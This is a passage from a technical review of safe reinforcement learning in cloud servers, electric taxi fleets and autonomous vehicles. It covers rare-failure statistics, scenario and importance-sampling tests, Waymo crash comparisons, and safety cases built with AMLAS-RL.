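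The service limit is also weaker than it sounds. A video slice could deliver nothing for 72 minutes and perfect video for the rest of the day, and its average cost would be exactly 0.05. The formula is even less suitable for the machine-control slice, where the promised success rate for transmissions is 99.999 per cent. If only 95 per cent succeeded, the cost would be 1 − 0.95/0.99999, or just under 0.05, and the slice would meet the limit with 5,000 times the promised failure rate. The real performance may have been much better, but a violation rate of zero doesn't show that. A cost based on the failure rate, such as the number of failed transmissions divided by the number allowed, would show whether it was.

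### Cloud servers

Cloud servers run small management programs alongside customers' software. A program that lends out idle processor cores may have to make a decision every 25 milliseconds, faster than a car does. *SOL* (Wang, Berger and colleagues, 2022) counted 77 such management programs on Microsoft's Azure platform and estimated that 35 per cent of them belong to classes that could benefit from learning on the server itself. None did so in production at the time. The SOL framework requires developers to write safeguards before they deploy such a program.

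Their RL example decides when to overclock a processor, meaning to run it faster than its normal speed. This speeds up some software but uses more power and can shorten the hardware's life. Once a second, the program reads the number of instructions completed per second and the current clock speed, computes a reward from them, and chooses the next speed. It picks a random speed 10 per cent of the time. Four safeguards surround it:

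- **Data.** It discards readings outside the physically possible range.
- **Policy.** It compares the reward from overclocking with the reward expected at normal speed. If overclocking has done too badly over the last ten seconds, the program ignores the policy's choices and uses normal speed, but continues its random trials so that the policy can recover.
- **Delay.** If no fresh decision arrives within five seconds, it returns to normal speed.
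- **Outcome.** It measures the share of processor cycles that do work rather than wait. If this stays low over 100 seconds, it returns to normal speed whatever the policy recommends.

The learning part of the program runs separately from the part that sets the clock speed, so the latter can still take a safe action when the server is too busy to run the learning part. Staff can't check a decision every second on a platform with millions of servers, but a single command lets them stop the program and restore normal speed without knowing how it works.

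In the experiments, the program improved performance by up to 41 per cent and used 2.25 times less power than permanent overclocking. In one simulated failure, power use rose by 18 per cent with the safeguards and by 268 per cent without them. This is unusually direct evidence for run-time checks, because the researchers simulated the same failure in both cases.

The safeguards still share a weakness with the reward. The program has no access to the inner workings of customers' software, so it uses instructions per second as a measure of useful work. Software that loops while it waits for data completes many instructions without achieving anything. It would probably produce a high reward and pass the outcome check, because both depend on how busy the processor is. The wasted power is tolerable here, but a similar overlap between reward and safeguard in a power grid or a car could hide a serious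 fault.

### Electric taxi fleets

Empty taxis tend to collect where passengers get out, which may not be where the next passengers are waiting. Rebalancing means sending empty cars to other districts in advance. Electric taxis complicate this because some need to charge, and a district may have too few free chargers. *A Robust and Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Electric Vehicle Rebalancing Method* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2022) applies robust constrained RL to this problem. Three of its five authors, Wang, Miao and Zou, also developed the robust primal-dual algorithm.

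Each district has its own agent, and all the agents share one policy. An agent reads the number of vacant cars, low-battery cars, passenger requests, free chargers and total chargers in its district, along with the time and location. It then decides what share of its vacant cars and of its low-battery cars to keep, and what share to send to each neighbouring district. The reward is the negative of the distance these cars travel.

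The constraint concerns fairness. For district i, let Dᵢ be the number of requests, Vᵢ vacant cars, Eᵢ free chargers and Cᵢ all chargers. Restated as a cost, unfairness at each step is

c = Σ |Eᵢ/Cᵢ − E/C| + Σ |Dᵢ/Vᵢ − D/V|,

where the letters without an index are totals for the city. If two districts have ten vacant cars each, and one has ten requests and the other 30, their ratios are 1 and 3. The city's ratio is 2, so the second sum is 1 + 1 = 2. The limit is 20 per step.

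The agents must minimise distance while keeping this cost within its limit, both in the worst case over a contamination set in which 5 per cent of transitions can lead to any state. With γ = 0.99, this shortens the planning horizon from about 100 steps to 17. The set doesn't represent any particular error in the demand forecast, such as underestimating the crowd after a concert.

He and colleagues built a simulated city from the GPS, payment and charging records of real electric taxis. They changed some of the simulator's settings between training and testing, including those that generate passenger requests. The table gives averages over ten tests of 25 steps each, with a limit of 500 on total unfairness. An order expires if the passenger waits more than 20 minutes.

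| Method | Distance (× 10⁵) | Unfairness | Expired orders | Orders served |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust constrained RL | 2.06 | 292 | 120 | 99.82% |
| Robust RL, unfairness as a fixed penalty | 1.98 | 1,812 | 1,607 | 93.06% |
| Standard multi-agent RL (MADDPG) | 1.94 | 680 | 3,460 | 85.06% |
| Constrained optimisation | 1.88 | 383 | 1,610 | 93.05% |
| Equal split among districts | 2.15 | 409 | 69 | 99.69% |
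| Random split | 2.43 | 630 | 3,680 | 84.34% |
| No rebalancing | – | 4,318 | 7,640 | 66.89% |

The clearest test of robustness compares the robust version with a method that had the same networks and fairness constraint but ignored model uncertainty. The robust version drove 19.6 per cent less and was 75.8 per cent fairer. (The paper's abstract swaps these two figures.) If the robust version's unfairness was again 292, the non-robust method's was about 1,200, more than twice the limit. The non-robust method presumably met the limit in training but exceeded it when the simulator changed, which is the failure that robust constrained RL aims to prevent.

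The second row shows the value of a constraint. A fixed penalty with a weight of 1 saved 4 per cent of the distance but produced six times the unfairness. He and colleagues tried only that weight, and a larger one might have done better, but one of the reasons to use a constraint is to avoid searching for the right weight.

The results are less favourable against simpler methods. The task was to minimise distance while keeping unfairness below 500. Constrained optimisation, using a model estimated from the same records, met that limit with 9 per cent less driving than robust constrained RL, so it was the better method by the stated objective. Robust constrained RL served many more passengers, but neither the reward nor the constraint included the number served. An equal split, in which a district keeps a fifth of its cars and sends a fifth to each of four neighbours, also met the limit. It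 served almost as many passengers as robust constrained RL, with only 4 per cent more driving and no training. If the operator wants to serve passengers, the objective should include them, and the methods would need to be compared again.

The fairness measure can also hide one badly served district, because it adds up the differences over the whole city. If every other district has about one request per vacant car, a single district could have 20 requests per car and the total would stay within the limit. A separate budget for each district, or a limit on the worst one, would prevent this. But neither would help if passengers in a neglected district stopped requesting taxis. The recorded demand would fall, the ratio would look normal, and nothing would prompt the policy to send more cars. To detect this, the operator needs a measure of demand that doesn't depend on past service, such as population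 or surveys.

Districts are also only one way to group passengers. A policy could treat all districts alike and still leave wheelchair users waiting for the few cars that can carry them. Limiting collisions in driving raises similar questions about who bears the risk, but they are unavoidable when allocating scarce cars, because a car sent to one district is unavailable to another.

### When conventional optimisation does as well or better

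Conventional optimisation needs a model of the system, a stated objective and explicit limits. Given these, it can calculate a plan without training, and engineers can change a limit without retraining a policy. All three are often available in resource management, so using RL there needs more justification than it does in driving.

The main advantage of RL is sometimes speed. *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Control of a District Cooling Energy Plant* (2022) reports that RL cut a plant's energy cost by 8 per cent compared with a baseline controller. Other studies had reported similar savings from model predictive control, but RL used only a fraction of the computing time during operation. That difference matters when a server must be controlled every second. A cooling plant on a five-minute cycle usually leaves enough time for a slower calculation, so the choice depends more on which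 method engineers can check and maintain.

RL is easier to justify when a good model is hard to build. Luo and colleagues chose it partly because predictive control would have required a detailed physical model of each building. They still had to choose 50 useful measurements from 176, repair faulty data, write dozens of expected relationships for their tests, and negotiate the 83 limits. They concluded that no standard RL algorithm would have worked without such changes. For a single building, this work may take as long as developing a model.

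The number of possible actions also affects how useful RL is. Existing solvers can't handle rearranging a grid's substations at full scale, so even an imperfect RL policy could help operators. Redispatch needs only one continuous value per generator. Marchesini and colleagues found that their RL controllers did badly at it, keeping the smallest grid running for at most 17 per cent of the month. They recommend considering optimisation solvers for problems with well-defined objectives and constraints, but they didn't run a solver on the same tasks, so the size of any advantage over RL is unknown.

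A comparison also depends on how good the conventional method is. The conventional optimiser in OnSlicing estimated the delay of one slice as traffic times data size divided by bandwidth, plus a constant. It used nearly three times as many resources as RL, but a better network model might have closed much of the gap. The taxi study's comparison is more informative because its optimiser used a model estimated from the same records as the simulator.

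Engineers can also combine the two approaches. A solver can enforce the limits it can express exactly, such as line capacities, while an RL policy narrows down the switching actions that are too numerous to search. Luo and colleagues' controller divides the work in a similar way. Ordinary search enforces the 59 limits on commands, and written rules choose the number of chillers. The neural networks check the remaining settings against the 24 limits on sensor readings and rank those that pass.

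## How much evidence testing and operation can supply

Trials are needed to show that a system meets limits on the outcomes of its commands, such as collisions or overheated servers, but the worst outcomes are so rare that even very large trials contain few of them.

### The arithmetic of rare failures

If a system fails with the same probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance of no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. When no failures occur, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on p is the value that makes this chance 0.05, which is about 3/n.

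To show fewer than one death per 100 million miles, which is close to the rate for American drivers, a fleet needs to drive about 300 million miles without a death. If one death occurs, the required distance rises to 474 million miles. Kalra and Paddock (2016) made the same kind of calculation for the RAND Corporation in *Driving to Safety*. For a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, they calculated 275 million miles, a figure quoted in *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles.

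Showing that a fleet is modestly safer than human drivers takes even longer. Suppose the fleet's true rate is 0.8 fatal crashes per 100 million miles and the human rate is 1. The fleet would have to drive about 5.4 billion miles for an even chance of showing the difference at 95 per cent confidence. It would have about 43 fatal crashes over that distance. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving alone cannot supply enough evidence about deaths and injuries.

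Even a rate of one injury crash per million miles means only one crash in 33,000 hours of driving at 30 miles an hour, or one in 1.2 billion decisions for a policy that acts ten times a second. Slow controllers also gather evidence slowly. If a cooling plant runs for a year without a failure, its operators can conclude only that it probably fails fewer than three times a year.

The trials also have to be independent. When a hundred cars running the same software pass the same road closure in one night, they provide much less information than if each had passed a different closure.

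### Training on a cost that is almost always zero

At one crash per 1.2 billion decisions, a training batch of a million decisions has about a 1 in 1,200 chance of containing a crash. A network that learns to predict the crash penalty at each step could predict zero at every step and almost never be wrong.

More simulation makes an estimated crash rate more accurate, but the relative error shrinks only with the square root of the number of crashes. At one crash per million miles, an estimate within about 10 per cent needs 100 crashes, or 100 million miles. Gigaflow, Apple's simulator, could cover that distance in about 22 hours. If fatal crashes occurred once every 100 million miles, estimating their rate with the same precision would take it three months. To detect that an update has raised the crash rate by 10 per cent, engineers would need roughly 800 crashes from each version, and a training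 run contains thousands of updates.

### Testing by scenario

Much of a car's mileage is uneventful, so testers can save time by staging the difficult parts. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) describes scenario-based testing in these terms, as a way to use representative and dangerous situations instead of relying only on total mileage. If scenario i occurs wᵢ times per mile and the car fails it with probability pᵢ, then

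failures per mile = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

Suppose a pedestrian steps out in front of the car once every 10,000 miles. If the car passes 300 varied tests of this event, it probably fails in fewer than 1 per cent of such events, or less than once per million miles. The 300 tests then replace three million miles of driving, provided that the frequency is right and the tests resemble the real events.

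Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a track at the University of Michigan. The system had 6 of the 14 competencies they looked for and crashed about three times per 1,000 miles, which they estimated to be about 1,000 times the human rate. At that rate, 10,000 miles of driving would produce about 30 crashes, so testers can reject a bad system quickly, with far less evidence than they need to accept a good one.

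The sum above leaves out any scenario that nobody thought of. If a car always fails in some unlisted situation that it meets once every 10 million miles, and one such failure in ten kills someone, that situation alone causes a death every 100 million miles. Past crashes are a natural source of scenarios. Waymo reconstructed fatal human crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and reports that in simulation its software avoided all of them in the role of the driver who started the crash, and 82 per cent in the role of the other driver. But such a collection leaves out crashes that only a machine would cause.

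### Making failures more common

Importance sampling makes dangerous events more frequent in testing and then corrects the result. Let P(x) be the probability of run x in ordinary traffic, Q(x) its probability in the test, and F(x) equal 1 if the run ends in a crash and 0 otherwise. The crash probability in ordinary traffic is the average, over test runs, of

F(x) × P(x)/Q(x).

Suppose the car ahead brakes hard in one encounter out of 1,000, and the car controlled by the policy hits it in 1 per cent of those cases. The crash probability is then 1 in 100,000 per encounter. If the test makes the car ahead brake hard half the time, 10,000 encounters produce about 50 crashes. Each counts as 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 of a crash, so the estimate is 50 × 0.002/10,000, which is again 1 in 100,000. It would take about 5 million encounters in ordinary traffic to produce 50 crashes.

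The correction depends on knowing P. If drivers brake hard three times as often as the testers believe, the estimate is a third of the true rate. The error is worse when the test almost never produces a kind of failure that happens on the road. The test then misses that failure, and the calculated margin of error can still be small.

Testers also have to choose Q, which is hard when a crash depends on a sequence of moves by several vehicles. Feng and colleagues published an influential solution, *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, in *Nature* in 2023. They used RL to train the surrounding traffic to make dangerous moves at the right moments, and dropped uneventful moments from the training data so that the algorithm learned mostly from critical ones. They reported that this made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation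 for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) applies dense RL to surrounding traffic that adapts during testing. Feng also took part in the Autoware assessment.

A related method, adaptive stress testing, searches for likely failures without trying to measure their overall rate. An RL opponent controls disturbances such as other drivers' movements or sensor noise. Its reward is a bonus for causing a failure plus the logarithm of the probability of each disturbance it uses. A disturbance with probability 0.01 reduces its reward by 4.6, and three reduce it by 13.8, so it learns to cause failures that require few unlikely disturbances. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (2022) combines the two aims by using methods similar to RL to estimate the probability of failure.

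When the opponent finds a failure, engineers can replay it and decide whether it could happen on a road. If it finds none, the policy may be safe or the search may have been poor. The opponent can also repeat one easy kind of crash, such as ramming the car from behind, without searching for others.

### Proving properties of a network

Formal verification avoids the problem of rarity, because a proof covers every input in a stated range, including ones that testers would never meet. Take a tiny network that reads x, the spare gap to the car ahead in tens of metres, and sets the acceleration in m/s² to

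u = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1).

Engineers want to prove that the acceleration u never exceeds 1.5 when x lies between 0 and 2. A quick method bounds each term separately. The first term lies between 0 and 2, and the second, which is subtracted from it, lies between 0 and 1. So u lies between −1 and 2, a range too wide to prove the limit. A more exact method treats each on/off combination of the two terms as a separate case. When x is at most 1, the second term is zero and u = x. When x is above 1, u = x − (x − 1) = 1. The acceleration therefore never exceeds 1, which is within the limit of 1.5.

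The number of cases can double with each additional unit. A network with 96 units, about the size of the one that controlled Sun and colleagues' simulated robot, has up to 2⁹⁶ cases, or about 8 × 10²⁸. Solvers can rule out many cases at once, but this growth still limits exact proofs to fairly small networks or narrow questions.

A limit on one action also doesn't show that a whole journey is safe. To show that, engineers have to combine the network with a model of the car and calculate which states the car can reach after many steps. Rounding each step outwards keeps the proof valid, but the calculated set may grow until it includes crashes that can't happen. Engineers can instead divide the states into a finite number of cells, as in the water-tank shield, but this also depends on an accurate model. Cameras add a problem that faster solvers won't remove, which is that nobody can write a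 formula for the set of all images that show a child.

### When a simulator counts as evidence

Most of these methods run in a simulator, so their results are reliable only if the simulator is accurate near a failure. Suppose a simulated car brakes at 7 m/s² and the real one at 6.65 m/s², which is 5 per cent less. The two cars would look much the same in ordinary driving. From 15 m/s, however, the simulated car stops in 16.1 metres and the real one in 16.9. If an obstacle is 16.5 metres away, the simulator records a safe stop, while the real car hits the obstacle at 2.4 m/s.

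A credible comparison therefore includes hard braking, poor grip and late detections, and covers the specific outcome engineers want to make a claim about. They should record the simulator's prediction before each physical test and avoid tuning it on the same tests, since a model can fit its tuning data and still predict new cases badly. By the same rule of three, if simulator and track agree on the outcome of 300 matched tests, they might still disagree in up to 1 per cent of similar cases.

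Testing a policy in a simulator it wasn't trained in also helps, because the policy may have learned to exploit errors in the training simulator. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested their policy this way on three outside benchmarks. But two simulators can share an error, especially about how people react to a driverless car.

### What driverless fleets have recorded

Driving on public roads provides evidence without a simulator, and one fleet, Waymo's, has now driven far enough to support statistical conclusions about injuries. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five US metropolitan areas up to June 2026. The table gives crashes per million miles.

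| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row implies about three crashes where the benchmark predicts 58. Three is a small count, but chance can't plausibly explain so large a difference. Waymo does not report a separate result for deaths, because it has driven too few miles. Even with no deaths in 271 million miles, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1.1 per 100 million miles.

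These are the company's own figures. The methods come from peer-reviewed work, including *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025). Over 56.7 million miles, they found 96 per cent fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections than the human benchmark, and no significant increase in any of 11 crash types. TechSpot points out that the earlier peer-reviewed studies also came from Waymo.

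The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, independently compared Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers. For the preprint *Rise of the machines* (2026), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger read the crash reports that companies had filed with the government and judged which incidents a reasonable person would have reported to the police. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) reports 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, 68 per cent below the human rate. These judgements are subjective, but the researchers would have had to miss about two-thirds of the reportable crashes for Waymo's true rate to match the human one. The reduction ranged from 76 per cent in Phoenix to 35 per cent in San Francisco, except in Austin, where a small sample showed 4 per cent more crashes than the human rate.

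### Disputed human baselines

Waymo reports a 90 per cent reduction for San Francisco, but its figure is for injury crashes and covers a longer period. Part of the difference may come from the baseline. Waymo weights human crash rates towards the districts where its cars drive most, while Teoh and colleagues used rates for the whole urban area. Weighting is reasonable, since busy streets have more crashes, but it raises the benchmark for a fleet that drives mainly in dense districts.

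Waymo also assumes that 32 per cent of human drivers' injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without this correction, the injury crash rate for human drivers would be about 2.6 per million miles, and the reduction would be 74 per cent.

Waymo compares its cars with the average for all human drivers, including those who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. The company defends this comparison because it measures the effect of adding its cars to existing traffic. Sober, attentive drivers would be a harder standard to meet, but nobody records how many miles they drive. Comparing Waymo's cars with newer human-driven cars is easier. According to Waymo, a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles found that the company's cars had 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than all human-driven vehicles and 90 per cent fewer than recent models, so the age of the cars made little difference.

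**Which roads.** Neither comparison includes freeways. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that they account for 22 per cent of human drivers' police-reported crashes.

A driverless car may also have nobody inside to injure. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compared similarly severe crashes and found that 28 per cent of those involving driverless cars injured someone, against 66 per cent of those involving human-driven cars. Counting only driverless cars with passengers raises their figure to 44 per cent, which closes about 42 per cent of the gap. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that airbag crashes have fallen by about as much as injuries. This is a good answer for the overall crash rate, but empty cars still affect the injury figures.

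The reports come from the operators. Jang used a language model to classify their written descriptions and checked it against 26 crashes in which the recorded contact points showed the automated car striking the other vehicle. The model identified only seven of these, and Jang concludes that its classifications reflected the operators' framing of the crashes.

Waymo's competitors publish little or no mileage data, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports that the industry has no common standard for measuring safety claims.

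### A whole system, not a learning method

Waymo's crash rate depends on its sensors, maps, planning software, speed choices, service area and remote staff, who can give a car extra information in a confusing situation. Waymo researchers have trained driving policies with RL (Lu et al., 2022), but their study doesn't show what the fleet runs today. The low crash rate is therefore evidence about the Waymo service as a whole, and an engineer at another company can't use it to show that an RL policy is safe.

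Isolating RL's contribution would require a comparison in which only the training method differed. Two groups of otherwise identical cars could drive the same streets, one using an RL policy and the other an imitation policy. At Waymo's present injury rate, each group would need to drive about 24 million miles to have a good chance of detecting a doubling of injury crashes. Simulation is cheaper and safer, but the doubts about the simulator would apply again.

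### How far old evidence supports a new policy

Waymo's 271 million miles also combine many software versions. The company says that splitting them would leave too little data for each version, and that it judges every new release separately before deployment. In the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, one contributor agrees with the safety researcher Phil Koopman that assuming nothing changes is normally wrong, but still finds the calculation useful because a claim that lacks enough evidence even under that generous assumption is clearly too strong.

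Evidence from an old policy can still apply where the new policy behaves the same way. Suppose engineers find that a retrained policy acts differently in only 1 per cent of miles, and want to show that these miles add less than one injury crash per million miles overall. The crash rate in the changed miles must then be below 100 per million. Showing this takes 30,000 crash-free changed miles instead of 3 million ordinary ones.

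This saving depends on finding all the changes. A policy that merges one second earlier meets different traffic afterwards, so comparing its actions with the old policy's on recorded journeys will miss some consequences. The differences may also be concentrated in rare, dangerous situations. Retraining can alter most of a network's weights at once, which makes its effects harder to trace than those of a changed line in hand-written software.

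A gradual release catches large mistakes early. Suppose engineers think there is a 10 per cent chance that an update has raised the injury crash rate to ten times Waymo's current rate, and otherwise expect the rate to be unchanged. If the first million miles pass without an injury crash, that chance falls to about 0.03 per cent. Serious crashes are too rare for a gradual release to catch an increase in them early. If an update tripled Waymo's rate of serious crashes, there would still be about an even chance of seeing none in 20 million miles.

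### Learning during operation

Engineers can test a frozen policy as one fixed object. If the policy keeps learning in service, they have to show that the learning process will produce acceptable policies from whatever data it receives. Those data depend partly on the policy's own actions, so a bad update can distort the data for the next one. If each car in a fleet learns separately, each has its own policy, and evidence about one may not apply to the rest.

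Each daily version of Luo and colleagues' cooling controller makes only 288 decisions. Even if none breaks a limit, that version's violation rate could still be about 1 per cent. Pooling many days gives a better estimate, but that estimate describes the retraining procedure under past conditions. A faulty sensor or an unusually hot week could still lead to a bad update.

Engineers can learn from service data without accepting this risk by training a new version offline, testing it and then releasing it as a frozen policy. Where a controller must adapt continuously, they can restrict what learning may change and prevent it from altering the checker. The cooling controller does this for its 59 limits on commands, so the evidence for those limits remains valid after every update. Engineers have to recheck compliance with the other 24 limits each time the controller's networks are retrained.

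## Building a safety case for a learned controller

Test results, proofs and service records each cover only part of a controller's behaviour. In a safety case, engineers argue that together they show the system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Standards or regulations for nuclear energy, medical devices and air traffic control already require safety cases. One for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to about 400 other documents, according to *Design and Automatic Generation of Safety Cases of ML-Enabled Autonomous Driving Systems* (Sivakumar, 2024).

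### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the vehicle collides on at most 10 per cent of missions". Evidence is a record that bears on the claim, such as a log of 500 test missions with 27 collisions. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. It is easy to leave out because the observed collision rate, 5.4 per cent, is already below the limit. The log supports the claim only if the test missions resemble real ones, the simulator is accurate and the tested policy is the one installed in the vehicle. Each of these conditions is another claim that needs its own evidence.

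Engineers often draw the whole structure as a tree, in a standard format called Goal Structuring Notation. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, describe its elements. For the delivery vehicle from earlier sections, they might look like this:

- Goal (a claim): the navigation controller meets its safety requirements in the stated environment.
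- Context: descriptions of the vehicle, the controller, the environment and the requirements.
- Assumption: the hazard analysis found the right requirements.
- Strategy: argue separately about how engineers developed the controller and how they installed it.
- Solution (a piece of evidence): the log of test missions.

A strategy splits a goal into smaller goals until evidence can support each one directly. The argument assumes that the hazard analysis found every danger. If it missed one, the vehicle can be unsafe even if every smaller goal is met.

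Researchers at the University of York developed AMLAS, a six-stage process for building a safety case for a machine-learning component. It first appeared in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021). Each stage comes with a template argument that engineers fill in for their own system. Templates save work, but Paterson and colleagues, who work at York, warn that reusing an argument where it doesn't fit can be dangerous.

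### From labelled examples to behaviour over time

AMLAS was written for supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples with known correct answers. Paterson and colleagues use the example of a stop-sign detector, which must detect a sign in 95 per cent of the video frames taken within 80 metres of it and falsely report one in fewer than 1 per cent of frames. Testers can check both limits by marking each frame right or wrong. At 30 frames a second, the limit on false reports would allow one about every three seconds, so it makes sense only if later software combines many frames.

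They usually can't do this with a driving action, because turning left may be safe or unsafe depending on what the vehicle does next. So Imrie and colleagues, also at York, adapted the process for reinforcement learning and called the result AMLAS-RL.

| Stage | Supervised learning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Describe the component and its environment, and give it safety requirements | The same |
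| 2. Safety requirements | Translate them into measures such as detection rates | Judge whole sequences of actions, often against the system's own requirements |
| 3. Data management | Collect separate datasets for development, internal tests and verification | Write separate plans for training, internal tests and verification |
| 4. Learning | Train models, choose one and record the reasons | Also design and record the reward and any costs |
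| 5. Verification | Test independently on unseen data | Test independently in new runs, including difficult situations |
| 6. Deployment | Test the component in the whole system and log its errors | Log the sequence of states and actions that led to each error |

The largest change is in the third stage. A policy's actions determine which states it visits, so engineers cannot collect all its data beforehand and must instead assure the source of the data, usually a simulator. AMLAS requires data to be relevant, accurate, balanced and complete, and Imrie and colleagues reinterpret each property. Relevance means that the simulated sensor readings match those of the real vehicle, and accuracy means that the simulated dynamics match the real dynamics. Balance means that the policy explores widely and revisits states where appropriate, and completeness means that the simulator covers the operating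 environment.

### The delivery vehicle, stage by stage

Imrie and colleagues demonstrate the process on a simulated two-wheeled vehicle that carries goods past eight unsafe zones and one obstacle. The vehicle starts with 250 units of energy and uses one per time step.

Scoping begins with a hazard and operability study, a structured search for ways in which a system could depart from its intended behaviour. It found that a total of around 20 time steps or more in unsafe zones could put the goods at substantial risk. This settles the ambiguity in the written requirement, which could also mean 20 steps per visit. Collisions matter because staff who recover a damaged vehicle could get hurt. The team set three requirements:

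- The vehicle reaches its destination before its energy runs out with a probability of at least 0.6.
- It spends no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones.
- It hits the obstacle on at most 10 per cent of missions.

The team did not need to translate these requirements in the second stage, because the policy fully controls the vehicle's movement. A policy that controlled only the steering would need narrower requirements. The team also marked the limits on unsafe zones and collisions as conflicting with the aim of reaching the destination, so that the engineers would know where the policy might trade safety for reward.

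In the third stage, all objects are placed at random for training. The training plan initially has 500 runs, each of which ends at the destination, at a collision or after 500 steps. The internal test plan has 1,000 trials. A separate verification team writes its own test plan, which the developers don't see while they build the policy. The team's plan includes 250 trials that start only 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle.

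Imrie and colleagues state that the simulator captures the vehicle's dynamics perfectly. That claim is reasonable for a vehicle that exists only in that simulator, but it leaves the hardest part of the accuracy requirement untested. They plan a later demonstration with a physical robot.

The fourth stage produces the policy, which takes 48 range-sensor values and sets the speeds of the two wheels. Its reward is progress towards the destination minus a penalty. In the July 2025 version of the paper, the penalty is −0.1 in an unsafe zone and −10 for a collision. The printed formula subtracts these negative numbers, so it adds 10 to the reward for a collision. The training curves show successful missions rising much faster than collisions, which suggests that the software used the intended signs. A reviewer of a real safety case would have to check the code, because a reward with the wrong sign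 is a serious fault and easy to overlook.

After the trained policy passed its internal tests, the verification team ran random trials and the trials near the obstacle. They then used model checking, which calculates whether a mathematical model satisfies a stated property. Their model was a Markov chain, a set of simplified states with a probability for each move between them, which they estimated from 5,000 further trials.

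| | Requirement | Internal tests | Random verification tests | Starts near the obstacle | Model checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missions completed | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Average time steps in unsafe zones | At most 20 per mission | 15.94 | 15.51 | 23.48 | 17.52 |
| Missions with a collision | At most 10% | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

Near the obstacle, the vehicle failed to meet two of its three requirements. Imrie and colleagues advise returning to the third stage to reconsider the training, test and verification plans.

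The vehicle therefore never reached the sixth stage, in which the team would have tested the policy as part of a complete delivery, including the tasks before and after the drive. For example, a policy might have learned to drive everywhere in reverse, which could earn full reward but damage the goods. If the team traced logged failures to particular actions, it could add a shield that replaces those actions.

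### How strong the vehicle's evidence is

The internal result of 60.2 per cent, or 602 of 1,000 missions, is only two missions above the minimum. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 57 to 63 per cent, and a policy with a true rate of 58 per cent would do at least this well about one time in 12. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is at least 60 per cent, the vehicle would have needed to complete about 626 missions.

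The failure near the obstacle is also uncertain. A policy with a true completion rate of 60 per cent would have a 24 per cent chance of scoring 57.6 per cent or less in 250 trials. Sending the policy back was still the right decision, because the burden is on the developers to show that it is safe. By that standard, the trials near the obstacle also failed to establish that the policy met the collision limit, because 19 collisions in 250 trials are compatible with a true rate of about 11 per cent.

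It is also unclear whether the completion requirement applies to these starts. The random tests estimate how often the vehicle completes an ordinary mission, but the targeted tests use missions chosen to be difficult, so a vehicle could complete 57 per cent of those and still complete more than 60 per cent overall. If the rate must hold from every starting area, the requirement should include that condition.

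The limit of 20 steps in unsafe zones applies to each mission, but the team checked only the average, which can stay below the limit even when some missions far exceed it. The team already recorded the time spent in unsafe zones in each trial, so it could have counted the missions that exceeded the limit. Early collisions also lower the average, because a crashed vehicle adds no more steps.

Running out of energy has a similar effect. If the vehicle stops in an unsafe zone, the goods remain exposed until someone collects them, but the count stops when the trial ends. In the internal tests, 60.2 per cent of missions succeeded and 7.56 per cent ended in a collision, so about 32 per cent must have run out of energy. Successful missions used only 89 of the 250 units of energy on average, so many of the failures may be cases in which the vehicle got stuck, which would justify a separate requirement.

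A collision rate of 7.56 per cent over 1,000 trials would mean 75.6 collisions, so either the percentage or the number of trials must be wrong, unless the team calculated the percentage in some other way.

The formulas for model checking contain a more serious error. The paper numbers a collision as state 2 and arrival as state 3, then requires a probability of at least 0.6 for state 2 and at most 0.1 for state 3. As written, the formulas require the vehicle to crash on at least 60 per cent of missions and arrive on no more than 10 per cent. The labels are correct in the reported results, so this may be only a printing mistake. But a model checker tests exactly the formula it receives, so it would reject the trained policy and accept one that crashed on every mission.

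Even with correct formulas, the agreement between model checking and testing adds limited support. Both use the same simulator, so neither can reveal the simulator's errors. The Markov chain also describes the vehicle only by its energy, its distances from the obstacle and the unsafe zones, and whether it has crashed or arrived. If these values match, the chain assigns the same risk to a vehicle heading towards the obstacle as to one heading away from it. If each state also included a count of steps in unsafe zones, model checking could calculate the probability that a mission exceeds 20 such steps, which the tests did not report.

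Repeated attempts also make it more likely that a policy will pass by chance. Suppose the true completion rate near the obstacle stays at 57 per cent however often the developers retrain. Each new policy then has about a 19 per cent chance of reaching 60 per cent in 250 trials, and the chance that at least one of five does so is 64 per cent. A safety case should therefore report every attempt. The verification team also needs new tests after each failure, because the developers now know what the old ones contained.

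### Other safety arguments for reinforcement learning

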